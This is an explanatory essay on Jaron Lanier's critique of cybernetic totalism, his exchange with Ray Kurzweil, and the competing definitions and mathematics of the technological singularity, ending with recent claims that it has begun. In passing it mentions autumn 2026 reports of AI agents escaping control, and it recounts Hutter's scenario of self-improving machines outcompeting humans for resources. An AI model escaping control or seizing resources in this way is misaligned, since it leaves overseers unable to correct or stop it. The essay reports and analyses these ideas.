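# Jaron Lanier's critique of cybernetic totalism and the debate over whether the singularity is a coherent idea

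## Lanier's essay and the idea it attacked

A technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by technology, usually by machines more intelligent than people. Computer scientists and science-fiction writers discussed the idea through the 1990s, and by 2000 it had reached the cover of a national magazine. Jaron Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) attacked the idea. Lanier, a computer scientist who had spent his working life among people who believed in the singularity, argued that the prediction rests on beliefs about minds, evolution and computers that his colleagues had stopped examining. He called these beliefs cybernetic totalism, which is roughly the view that information processing is the only proper way to understand reality, people and culture. Some of the people he criticised soon answered him, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil answered at length the following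 summer. Philosophers and computer scientists still dispute who was right and whether "the singularity" names one definite claim.

### Jaron Lanier

Lanier turned 40 in 2000. He had made his name in virtual reality, which surrounds a person with a computer-generated scene that responds to their movements. After working at the games company Atari, he founded VPL Research in 1985 with Thomas Zimmerman, who had invented a glove that sends the position of the wearer's hand to a computer. VPL was the first company to sell virtual-reality goggles and gloves. It filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Kurzweil and Harvey Blume, who reviewed the essay for The American Prospect, both credit Lanier with coining the term "virtual reality".

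At the time of the essay, Lanier was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative, a coalition of research universities that wanted to build virtual reality into the internet. People in different places would work in one simulated space and feel that they were in the same room. The coalition showed its first prototypes that year.

Lanier has worked for Microsoft since 2006, and at Microsoft Research since 2009. The essay had used Microsoft's Word and PowerPoint as its examples of irritating software. Much of his later writing continues the essay's arguments. In 2006 he attacked what he called "digital Maoism", the habit of trusting anonymous collectives, such as the editors of Wikipedia, over individual authors. In his book *Who Owns the Future?* he argued that online firms grow rich on data they pay nobody for, and in 2023 he wrote in *The New Yorker* that artificial intelligence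 is less intelligent than its name suggests.

### What people were predicting in 2000

Lanier singled out Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) as a harsh recent statement of the creed. Kurzweil was also an engineer, who had built the first reading machine for the blind and had been writing software for some forty years. He argued, roughly, that the price of computation had been falling exponentially since the days of mechanical calculators and would keep falling, so that early in the new century an affordable machine would have the raw capacity of a human brain. Researchers who had studied the brain closely enough could write software to match, and the machines would then surpass humans.

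Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, put dates to these steps. He expected a thousand dollars to buy enough hardware to emulate a brain by 2020, and he expected the software around 2030. Nonbiological intelligence would come to dominate biological intelligence perhaps in 2040 or 2050. He gave the dates because he thought Lanier had got them wrong, and his complaint was fair. Lanier's essay placed the great break "maybe in about the year 2020", but by the estimates he was reporting, computers would only be about as powerful as brains that year. The gap matters because Lanier's main technical objection was that better hardware does not bring better software with it. Kurzweil's timetable did allow ten years for the software to catch up, though that may not have been enough.

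The same forecasts frightened Bill Joy, who had helped create the Java programming language and co-founded Sun Microsystems, the computer company that bought VPL's patents in 1999. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the cover story of *Wired* that April, he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) threatened to make human beings an endangered species. He traced his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he ran into Kurzweil in a hotel bar after both had spoken at a technology conference.

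Lanier, who thought Joy's article had finally brought the belief to public attention, found two separate scenarios in it. In the first, networked robots learn to manufacture things at the molecular scale, then to reproduce and improve themselves, and one day they clear humanity away as people clear a forest. In the second, the danger comes from people: once software can manipulate DNA cheaply, a single madman could design an epidemic that strikes one race. This scenario requires fast computers and good biological software but not a machine with its own intentions, so a reader could accept it and still reject the first.

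Kurzweil did not share Joy's alarm. He called technology a double-edged sword and expected serious new dangers, but he still thought the whole development was good on balance. This difference was secondary for Lanier, who disputed that the singularity was likely. Joy and Kurzweil both thought it was, and in that sense both were singularity advocates.

### Moore's law, exponential growth and recursive self-improvement

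Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. It describes what engineers have managed to do and is not a law of nature. By 2000 people used the name loosely for the falling price of computation. In Lanier's version, computation becomes roughly twice as fast for a given cost about every year and a half.

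A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d*. A quantity that doubles every eighteen months doubles twenty times in thirty years, which multiplies it by 1,048,576. That agrees with Lanier's estimate that a computer a million times faster than the one on his desk might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years.

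Two features of exponential growth bear on the whole dispute. First, the result is very sensitive to the doubling time. Kurzweil put the doubling time for processors at about one year by 2001, and at that rate thirty years brings a roughly billionfold increase. He and Lanier could therefore agree that computers were improving exponentially and still differ a thousandfold about the machines of 2030. Second, each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones together, so growth can look negligible for years and then seem sudden.

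Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's own work makes its successors more capable, is a different idea, though writers often conflate the two. Suppose engineers build a machine slightly better than themselves at designing machines. It designs a successor that is better still, and the successor does the same. If each generation also works faster than the last, the time between generations shrinks. If each took half as long as the one before, any number of generations would together take less than twice as long as the first. This arithmetic gives no reason to think that real design work would speed up in this way.

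Moore's law concerns hardware, which people designed throughout the period that Kurzweil and Lanier were discussing, so it does not supply this process. Self-improvement needs a program that can do the designing, and Lanier observed that someone would have to write the first one. In his judgement, human beings had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could. His opponents, as he understood them, hoped to avoid this difficulty by letting software evolve its own intelligence on ever faster machines.

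### Why only half a manifesto

Lanier took care that readers would not mistake the essay for a rejection of computers, writing that he was more delighted than ever to be working in computer science. He thought a flourishing computer culture already existed around the world that owed little to the technical elite and implicitly rejected its doctrines. A full manifesto would have described and promoted that culture, but he had written only the half about what was wrong.

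He also placed himself among the people he was criticising. He opened the essay by saying that he had spent twenty years inside a revolution whose dogma he did not accept, and he admitted that a computer scientist can hardly help being flattered by theories that put computation at the centre of reality. He said many of his friends expected the cataclysm in some form, but his own view was unpopular and even resented in his profession.

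Lanier shared his colleagues' belief in "huge and sudden changes in the near future", but he held that particular people would be responsible for whatever happened. Some of his forecasts were nearly as lurid as Joy's. If hardware kept improving while software stayed bad, he expected almost everyone alive to end up maintaining computers for a living, on what he called a planet of helpdesks. He thought bad software would also keep the great biological inventions expensive, so that perhaps only the very rich could buy extra intelligence for their children or a near-immortal body for themselves. He feared that by the middle of the century the rich and everyone else might hardly be recognisable as one species. Pointing out that technology changes a great deal is therefore not enough to answer his criticism of the singularity.

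### The exchange

Lanier published the roughly 9,000-word essay on Edge, an online forum run by the literary agent John Brockman. He had already used some of the material in *CIO Magazine* and the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. He addressed the new version to Edge's regular contributors, many of whom he held responsible for the revolution he was describing.

Lanier's essay was online by 25 September 2000, although the Edge page now carries the date 10 November 2000. Kurzweil cites a comment on the essay that the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote on 25 September. Four days later, Leitl (2000), in *Lanier's losing his edge?*, pasted the text into an email to the extropians list, a discussion group for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. He complained that Edge had broken the essay into fourteen pages. When Kurzweil's website reprinted Lanier's *Excerpts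 from "One Half of a Manifesto"* (2000) the next summer, it gave the original date as September 2000.

Thirteen people replied to the essay in the Reality Club, Edge's section for invited responses. Freeman Dyson, Philip Anderson, Lee Smolin and John Baez were physicists or mathematicians, Brooks was a roboticist, and Daniel Dennett was a philosopher. The others were mostly writers on science and technology, including the historian George Dyson, the novelist Bruce Sterling, Margaret Wertheim, Cliff Barney, Henry Warwick, *Whole Earth Catalog* founder Stewart Brand, and Kevin Kelly of *Wired*. Brooks and Smolin each wrote twice. Lanier had criticised both Dennett and Kelly by name. He had also wondered in the essay what the biologist Richard Dawkins thought of the coming cataclysm, and had named Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler alongside Kurzweil as its prophets, but Dawkins, Moravec and Drexler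 are not among the respondents.

*Wired* published Joy's warning in April and an edited version of Lanier's essay in December. The essay's subtitle there, preserved in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008), was "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines". It presented the argument about software first and left the philosophy to the body of the piece.

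Blume thought most readers had made the same choice. In his review he complained that respondents took the essay piecemeal and argued over practical matters, when its most distinctive objection was to the ambition to explain everything with one theory. His complaint has some merit, but Lanier had invited a piecemeal reading. He wrote that his point about real and ideal computers could stand apart from his more provocative positions, and that he hoped people would judge it separately.

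Kurzweil joined the exchange by accident, when he and Lanier spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta while Lanier was writing his answers to the Reality Club. Kurzweil showed slide after slide of exponential curves. Lanier responded with *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), which Edge published on 20 November and which questions whether we can learn anything about history as a whole from such curves. Kurzweil replied to both the essay and the postscript in a text dated 29 July 2001. He began by complimenting Lanier's work and agreeing with one of his six objections, then protested that Lanier had picked up only half of what he said in Atlanta.

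Lanier's essay refers to a "criticality", or to an eschatology, which is a doctrine about the end of history or of the world as we know it. It does not use the word "singularity", which was perhaps not yet the obvious choice. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the term a few years earlier, but Kurzweil's 1999 book mentions it in a single footnote, according to the magazine article *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Readers who already used the term recognised the target at once. In *A harrumph at the Singularity*, posted in November 2000, Fehlinger told the extropians list that Lanier was attacking what its members called Singularitarian thinking. Lanier took up the word in his postscript, where he applied it to Kurzweil's forecast and also, half in earnest, to the social upheaval he remembered from his 1960s childhood. Kurzweil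 remarked that the term had "divergent definitions" and chose one for his reply.

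## What people mean by the singularity

The definition Kurzweil chose in 2001 was one of many. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) listed nine senses of the term from the literature and noted that many writers mix several of them. This matters because different facts would make each sense true. Evidence that computers are getting cheaper ever faster, for example, supports one sense but has little bearing on another. Most later uses of the term go back to four statements.

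### Four definitions

The earliest meaning of the term comes from a second-hand account. In a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living as they do now. The remark does not mention intelligent machines. Any technology could bring about this singularity if it changed human life deeply enough to end its familiar arrangements. Ulam gave no test for when that has happened, and on a generous reading the spread of farming would have counted for people who had lived by hunting.

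I. J. Good, a British statistician, made a more exact claim in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that his text only implies that the process repeats. His claim depends on that repetition, because a single machine cleverer than its makers would not be an explosion if its successors were hardly better. Good also called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in the newsletter Telling the Future.

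In 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. Like Good, he expected progress to speed up once greater minds were driving it, but he added that at the singularity people would have to discard their existing models of the world, because from then on "a new reality rules". People can guess what other people will do with a new invention, but Vinge doubted that they could guess what much cleverer minds would do. In this sense, the singularity requires both that somebody creates a superhuman intelligence and that forecasts about the world after it fail. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, emphasized the first condition, calling the essential change the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.

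Kurzweil is associated with the idea of accelerating change. According to his law of accelerating returns, each stage of evolution or technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress grows exponentially. Successful technologies also attract more resources, so the rate of growth rises. In his reply to Lanier, however, Kurzweil chose to define the singularity as the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates biological intelligence, a definition that does not include acceleration. He put the date at roughly 2040 or 2050 and, according to the discussion site LessWrong, later changed it to 2045.

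Kurzweil expects this event soon because he thinks technology is accelerating, but it could happen without acceleration. Sandberg describes a model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence starts far below it, rises at a steady rate, and eventually overtakes it. Observers might still be surprised, because they notice differences near the human level much more than differences far below it. Technology could also accelerate for a long time in medicine or energy without machines dominating anything. Kurzweil also left "dominate" undefined. If it means doing most of the world's calculation, machines could dominate long before they made any important decisions.

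### Where the senses conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, tried to distinguish three of these ideas in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). For each school, he separated a modest core claim from a strong one. He counts himself, with Good, among the advocates of the intelligence explosion.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision |
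| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict that future at all |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Smarter minds are better at making minds smarter | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence arrives quickly |

The core claims support one another. If technological progress speeds up further progress, better minds are more likely to arrive, and they would both improve themselves and make the future stranger. But Yudkowsky complained that the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of machines smarter than people. This conflicts with the strong event-horizon claim, which holds that nobody can foresee anything about that period. It also conflicts with the strong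 explosion claim, because machines that think at the speed of transistors would not keep to the pace set by human engineers.

The strong versions of the event horizon and the intelligence explosion also contradict each other. On the first, nothing can be foreseen past the singularity, but the second is a prediction that self-improving machines will rapidly improve until they meet physical limits. Vinge also made a prediction about what lies past the horizon when he wrote that the human era would end shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence. If nothing can be foreseen past that point, forecasts of catastrophe are ruled out along with Kurzweil's hopeful ones.

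People can know where a process is heading without knowing how it will get there, at least when they know the machine's goal. A spectator who cannot predict a single move by Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, can still predict that it will beat a beginner. The usual argument for the strong version of the horizon is that you would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it will move, but predicting the winner doesn't require that. This is a good reason to reject the strong version. The weaker claim, that superhuman minds would make many forecasts unreliable, survives this objection.

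Other senses in Sandberg's list conflict more plainly. One group of writers uses "singularity" for an inflexion point, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. On a logistic, or S-shaped, curve, this happens when the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Some fields may already have passed this point. D. J. LePoire's model of the history of physics put the midpoint at 1925. Yudkowsky did not count this sense as a school of thought, because it identifies a point on a curve but includes no argument that anything follows from it. The economist Robin Hanson treats a singularity as a jump to a faster-growing kind of economy and counts the beginnings of farming and industry as earlier examples, so his sense is incompatible with the claim that the singularity is unique.

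Amnon Eden, who led a project on the singularity, divides the accounts differently in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016). In some, the superior minds are machines, and people may lose everything. In others, they are humans who have merged with technology and escaped disease and ageing. Eden calls these scenarios diametrically opposed and blames much of the dispute on journalists and critics who confuse them.

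He was right that a warning about one scenario is not an argument against the other, but he separates the two too sharply. Both could happen, and the same definition can cover both. Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion could begin with people who use brain implants to design better brain implants. Human enhancement could also turn out badly. Lanier, for example, fears that a rich minority could turn into a separate species.

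### When growth becomes infinite

In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity where it stops being finite. Sandberg lists infinite progress in a finite time as one of his nine senses of the word, but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. The mathematics is still useful because it distinguishes kinds of growth that are easily confused in ordinary language.

Let *x* stand for the level of some technology and *t* for time in years. Suppose that the level of technology determines how fast it improves:

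d*x*/d*t* = *k* *x*^*p*

The constant *k* sets the overall speed of improvement, and the exponent *p* determines how strongly that speed depends on the current level of technology. If *p* is 1, doubling the level of technology doubles the speed. If *p* is 0.5, doubling the level raises the speed by about 41 per cent, and if *p* is 2, the speed quadruples.

When *x* starts at 1, the solution is *x* = [1 + (1 − *p*)*kt*]^(1/(1 − *p*)) if *p* is not 1, and the exponential *x* = e^(*kt*) if *p* equals 1. The values for *k* = 0.1 are as follows.

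| Exponent *p* | *x* after 5 years | after 9 years | after 10 years | Time for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 years |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 6.9 years each time |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | infinite | 5, 2.5, 1.25 years |

When *p* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as the last column shows, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. An exponential grows very large but is finite at every date. Within this family of equations, only an exponent above 1 produces a mathematical singularity, which arrives at time 1/[(*p* − 1)*k*].

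The difference can take a long time to show. With *p* = 1.1 the curve becomes infinite after 100 years, but after ten years it has reached only 2.87, about 5 per cent above the exponential. Someone with ten years of imperfect data could hardly tell the two apart.

Sandberg thought some economists were too quick to reject exponents above 1 on the grounds that infinite knowledge in a finite time is impossible. Newton's theory of gravity also yields infinities in extreme cases, and physicists take them as a sign that the theory doesn't apply there but still use it elsewhere. A growth model could likewise fit well for decades and fail before the infinite point. The best-known case is a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, which fitted world population to a curve of the *p* = 2 kind and gave the date of infinity in its title as Friday 13 November 2026. Population has departed from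 the curve since about 1970.

Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, doubted that knowledge grows with an exponent above 1. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he preferred a rate proportional to *x* multiplied by its logarithm, where *x* is the amount of knowledge. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth under such a law overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil's preferred law therefore has no mathematical singularity, even though its growth is faster than exponential.

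Real improvements also come in steps, because somebody has to design, build and test each new system. Take the *p* = 2 case again, but let *x* improve only once a year, by 0.1*x*². After ten years it has reached about 6.1 instead of infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves more generally that if each round of improvement must take some minimum time, growth can be extremely fast but never infinite. To reach infinity, the rounds would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Training computers and making chips take time, so a true infinity is very unlikely, and the paper questions whether anyone in the field expects one.

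### An exponential has no special point

Kevin Kelly, who had replied to Lanier in 2000, objected to Kurzweil's singularity in a 2006 essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He pointed out that exponential growth is smooth, so the curve contains no event that could be the singularity. He is right about the mathematics, since a quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in any ten years, whether they start in 1950 or 2040. From any point on the curve, the past looks nearly flat and the future nearly vertical, so people in every period could think that the upward turn lay just ahead of them.

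In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He denied that he had ever meant an infinity. His metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from behind which no light reaches an outside observer, although in physics "singularity" refers to the point at the centre, where density becomes infinite. He also softened the metaphor by saying that seeing past the horizon would be difficult but not impossible, and that people could use their intelligence to infer something about life on the other side, as physicists do with black holes.

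This lets him make forecasts without contradicting himself, since people can partly see past the horizon. But it does not give the singularity a date. Kurzweil responded to that difficulty with the history of the internet. When its predecessor, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two periods of growth look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the later one changed ordinary life.

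The example supports his claim that smooth growth can have sudden consequences. It also shows that the date depends on how large a network must be before most people feel its effects, which the growth curve does not determine. If a quantity doubles every year, raising the threshold tenfold delays the date by little more than three years, so Kurzweil can be vague about the threshold and still give a fairly definite date. But this works only if he measures the quantity that matters. He expected the computers of the 2040s to have billions of times the power needed to simulate a brain. Nobody knows how much power they would need to dominate human intelligence, because that also depends on their software and on what people let them do.

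Kelly had also cited the writer Kevin Drum, who extended a chart from Kurzweil's book that plots major steps in biological and technological evolution on two logarithmic axes. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid", because a forecaster can extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear. He had used the chart to show that the steps had come faster and faster, not to predict when the next one would occur.

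### Participants and onlookers

A horizon depends on where the observer stands. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what different people would experience during a singularity. He used the strict definition, in which some observable quantity changes infinitely in a finite time. He thought the laws of physics would probably prevent this, but that turning the whole planet into the most efficient possible computer would come close enough. He imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world. He called them insiders, and called the ordinary humans watching them outsiders.

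Suppose first that the insiders keep turning a fixed amount of matter into better computers. For a while the outsiders can record what happens and study it in slow motion, but they keep falling further behind. The insiders could slow down to talk to them, but a human brain can absorb only so much. Eventually conversation stops, and the outsiders see something like a black hole from a safe distance and may no longer associate it with intelligence. Hutter supports this with a result from information theory that maximally compressed data look exactly like random noise. A society that stored and sent everything with perfect efficiency might therefore look like noise from outside.

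If the insiders instead spread their computers through more and more matter, the onlookers would compete with the machines for resources and lose. They could flee at first, but the expansion might become too fast to escape. The onlookers would not see intelligence become infinite in either case.

The insiders may not notice an explosion either. If their minds and their whole simulated world run twice as fast, each simulated day still contains as many thoughts as before, and every clock they can see has sped up too. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither group experiences one. He answers that a speed explosion has happened by definition, since computing power has grown without limit, but that who perceives an intelligence explosion depends on what has sped up. Minds that sped up while their surroundings did not would certainly notice.

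Hutter's argument depends on the large assumption, which he states openly, that a computer could simulate everything relevant in nature, including human minds. The argument also puts the participants wholly inside the simulation. If an engineer with an ordinary body had software assistants that became a thousand times faster, she would belong to neither of his groups, and she could measure the change with her office clock. Still, Hutter's two observers show that Good's definition and Vinge's can apply separately, because the outsiders reach a limit on prediction without ever seeing machines of unlimited intelligence.

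### Declarations that it has begun

Since 2025 several well-known people have declared that the singularity has started, though they do not all mean the same thing. Such a claim makes more sense if the singularity is a period of time rather than an infinity. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) allows for this by describing the singularity as "an event or phase" that will radically change civilisation.

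Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The event horizon is Vinge's idea, and "takeoff" comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion. The rest of the essay supports neither and instead describes accelerating change. Altman forecast what AI systems would do in 2026 and 2027, which he could not do if a horizon strictly blocked prediction. He expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, so human affairs as we know them would largely continue. He also called progress "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is almost exactly Kelly's point.

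He did see the beginnings of Good's process in scientists' use of AI to speed up AI research. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but granted that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. Fortune (2025) nevertheless took his event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. The two readings require very different evidence. A programmer who works faster with an AI assistant satisfies the larval version, but Good's explosion requires machines that can continue the work through many generations.

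*The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* (prinz, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had said we have entered the singularity. The statement, as reported, includes no definition and would fit any of the four senses.

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes at length the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in September 2026 that the singularity "has already started" but is "wildly unevenly distributed". OpenAI had recently announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Aaronson wrote that he still unloads the dishwasher, but does not expect that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem. He is using "singularity" to mean machines overtaking people, applied to one field. As a test, he imagined sending the recent news back twenty years, and thought he would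 then have agreed that it looked like the beginning of an AI singularity.

The test guards well against sceptics who cheat by raising the standard each time a machine meets it, but it does not specify what the standard was. People in 2006 already meant several things by "singularity", and Kelly and Kurzweil were arguing about it that spring. A mathematician in 2006 who took the word to mean machines outdoing human thinkers might well agree with Aaronson, while someone waiting for machines to redesign themselves without help would want to know more. Telling the Future considered the same Navier–Stokes announcement that autumn, along with reports of AI agents escaping control, and its author did not know whether a singularity was approaching.

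Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most public declaration, telling an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok in October 2026 that "the singularity is here" (lecture printed in Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). In May he had still put the decisive step in the future, writing in his newsletter that people might soon build a system able to develop its own successor (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). In the lecture, he defined the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. Although he quoted Vinge and called the lecture *Inside the Event Horizon*, his definition again describes accelerating change, with AI as the cause.

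Clark's definition is clear enough to test. He told his audience that for half a century the number of researchers had risen while each one's productivity fell, so AI would have to reverse a long decline. His evidence was a set of striking cases: mathematical problems to which AI systems had proposed solutions, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and Anthropic's own researchers, who were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. These cases show that AI can contribute to research, but they do not measure the pace of science as a whole, which Clark said "will speed up" in the coming years. By his own definition, he had evidence that a singularity might be starting and a forecast that it would continue. He acknowledged that he is taking part in the events he describes.

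### An ambiguous word or an incoherent idea

An idea is incoherent if its parts cannot all be true together. Having several meanings does not make "singularity" incoherent in this sense. None of the four definitions is incoherent either, although von Neumann's is vague and Vinge's is reasonable only in its weaker form. The idea becomes incoherent when someone combines the strong claims, for instance by giving a detailed timetable for a period they also call unknowable.

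Critics had used the differences between accounts to argue that there was no single idea to discuss. Eden replied that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century share three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. These elements do describe a recognisable family of predictions, but partly because Eden stretches "discontinuity" to cover anything from a few hours to several decades. A transition that takes decades may be very important, but it need not involve a break at any point. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he thinks the transition would be no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier ones.

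Confusion does practical harm when an argument changes the meaning of "singularity" partway through. For example, someone cites the falling price of computation, which is evidence of accelerating change, and concludes that machines will soon redesign themselves without limit. Critics can make the same mistake by showing that infinite growth is impossible and thinking they have refuted Good's argument, which doesn't mention infinity.

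Some advocates of the intelligence explosion have responded by giving up the word "singularity". Muehlhauser (2012) set it aside because the public associates it with claims he did not want to defend. He refused to assume that Moore's law would continue, that better hardware determines progress in software, or that faster computers think faster. Lanier's complaint that cheap hardware does not bring good software is therefore a much weaker objection to Muehlhauser than to Kurzweil. Lanier's other complaint, that nobody has shown how to write the program that would start the process, applies to both.

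## Cybernetic totalism and its six beliefs

Lanier's complaints about software were only part of his case. He thought the prediction of a coming cataclysm rested on five other beliefs, which he discussed first. He called his list "a partial roster" and did not say what else might belong on it. Here are the six beliefs in plain words, in his order.

1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality. Lanier remembered the thrill of early computer graphics in the 1970s, when programmers could feel that they had created every possible image at once, since any picture is just another arrangement of the same bits.
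2. People are nothing more than such patterns. Lanier recalled Dennett telling him that humans were simply specialised computers, and that insisting on a deep difference between the two was a sentimental waste of time.
3. Subjective experience, or what it is like to be someone, either does not exist or does not matter. Lanier's opponents would typically tell him that experience is an illusion, which arises because one part of the machine has to model the rest.
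4. Darwin's account of evolution, or something like it, is also the one superior account of creativity and culture. According to some theories of thought, for example, the brain produces random ideas that compete until only the best survives.
5. Moore's law will make computers better in kind as well as faster. Some of Lanier's colleagues imagined a neural network, a program loosely modelled on nerve cells, growing so large and fast that it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system.
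6. Biology and physics will soon merge with computer science, and computers will overwhelm people. Engineers might then edit living tissue as they edit a computer's memory and, for instance, stop a body from ageing.

Some of the six beliefs are philosophical claims and others are forecasts. No experiment could settle whether information is the "ultimate" way to understand reality, but readers can check whether software improved or whether the world changed beyond recognition around 2020.

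### Why "cybernetic"

The mathematician Norbert Wiener used "cybernetics" to mean the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback. A helmsman sees the ship drifting off course, turns the wheel against the drift and looks again. A thermostat controls a room's temperature in much the same way.

Lanier found the word problematic but wanted one that would unite the ideas he was criticising and link them to an earlier generation of thinkers. He insisted that he was not equating cybernetics with cybernetic totalism, and he praised Wiener for exploring humanely how far the comparison could go. In *Re: Lanier's losing his edge?*, a reply to Leitl on the extropians list, Fabulich (2000) agreed that Wiener would be flabbergasted at what some people hoped to do with his research.

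A few paragraphs later, however, Lanier wrote that Wiener, Claude Shannon and Alan Turing had articulated the belief that information is the ultimate and best way to understand reality. That is already the totalist belief, so Lanier presents Wiener both as a humane scientist and as a founder of the dogma. Perhaps he meant only that the pioneers made the dogma possible.

### A useful description or the only one

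Lanier accepted that people and cultures can be described as systems that process information, but he objected to moving from "recognizing a great metaphor" to "treating it as the only metaphor", which he compared to moving from humble science to dogmatic religion. One can think of a person as a gene's way of propagating itself, as Dawkins does, or as a machine's way of making more machines, as the media theorist Marshall McLuhan did. Lanier thought both perspectives workable and sometimes even beautiful, but he complained that his friends "confuse the viability of a perspective with its triumphant superiority". He quoted the anthropologist Steve Barnett's observation that a person could equally well be excrement's way of making more excrement.

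The point of Barnett's joke is that a description of this form is always possible, so being able to give one is no evidence that it is the best. But some descriptions explain more than others. Thinking about genes helps biologists understand why a worker bee dies defending the hive, since its relatives carry many of the same genes, while Barnett's version explains nothing comparable.

Lanier also leaves out a middle position in his contrast, that a description can be the best available for one subject without being the right one for everything. An epidemiologist may find that the best way to forecast an outbreak is to treat people as points in a network that pass on infections, but this does not commit her to thinking of her children that way.

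Dennett, whom Lanier named as a cybernetic totalist, took something like this middle position in *The Computational Perspective* (2001), a talk that Edge published a year after the manifesto. He held that people can interpret almost any process as computation and that they usually learn something by doing so. He treated this as a question of strategy rather than truth, and warned that the idea "loses its sense" if everything counts as computational.

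Dennett also described the world at several levels. At the physical level there is matter in motion. At the design level, where he put software, an observer asks how a thing works and what keeps its patterns going. At the intentional level, the observer treats something as an agent with beliefs and desires. For example, a physiologist can explain how blood reaches a blushing man's face, but the man is blushing because he thinks a woman knows something about him that he wishes she didn't. Dennett thought nobody could see that by inspecting the man's neurons one at a time. He put persons at a still higher level because they are moral agents, and he said that they have free will and trees do not.

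Dennett uses so many kinds of description that he hardly believes in only one, but he did have some of the sympathies Lanier attributed to him. In the same talk, he called growth and reproduction "basically computational" and said that computation explains why the patterns in DNA and in written texts exist at all. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* he had written that people are "a sort of robot", a line that Harvey Blume quoted in The American Prospect. Dennett therefore comes close to the belief that people are "no more than" patterns of information, although that phrase leaves out the importance he gives to culture and morality. He does not go as far as the belief about reality as a whole, since he treats gravity as a matter for physics. He gave the talk after Lanier's attack, and may have been more careful in it than in debate.

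Lanier had an explanation for why clever people start treating a useful description as the only one. Every so often, he thought, the members of an academic discipline claim that their viewpoint contains all the others, a habit he called "campus imperialism". Physicists had made this claim for much of the twentieth century. Technologists could now make it more convincingly because their inventions were changing everyone's life, but he pointed out that greatly influencing the world is different from understanding it. He may be right about the motive, but a belief held out of vanity can still be true.

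### Four claims in the sixth belief

Lanier presented the sixth belief as a single dramatic idea, but it contains at least four claims. The first is that computing will merge with biology and physics, making living things and ordinary matter as changeable as software. The second is that machines will overwhelm people. The third is that both will happen very soon, "maybe in about the year 2020". The fourth is that being human afterwards will be either impossible or something nobody can now imagine.

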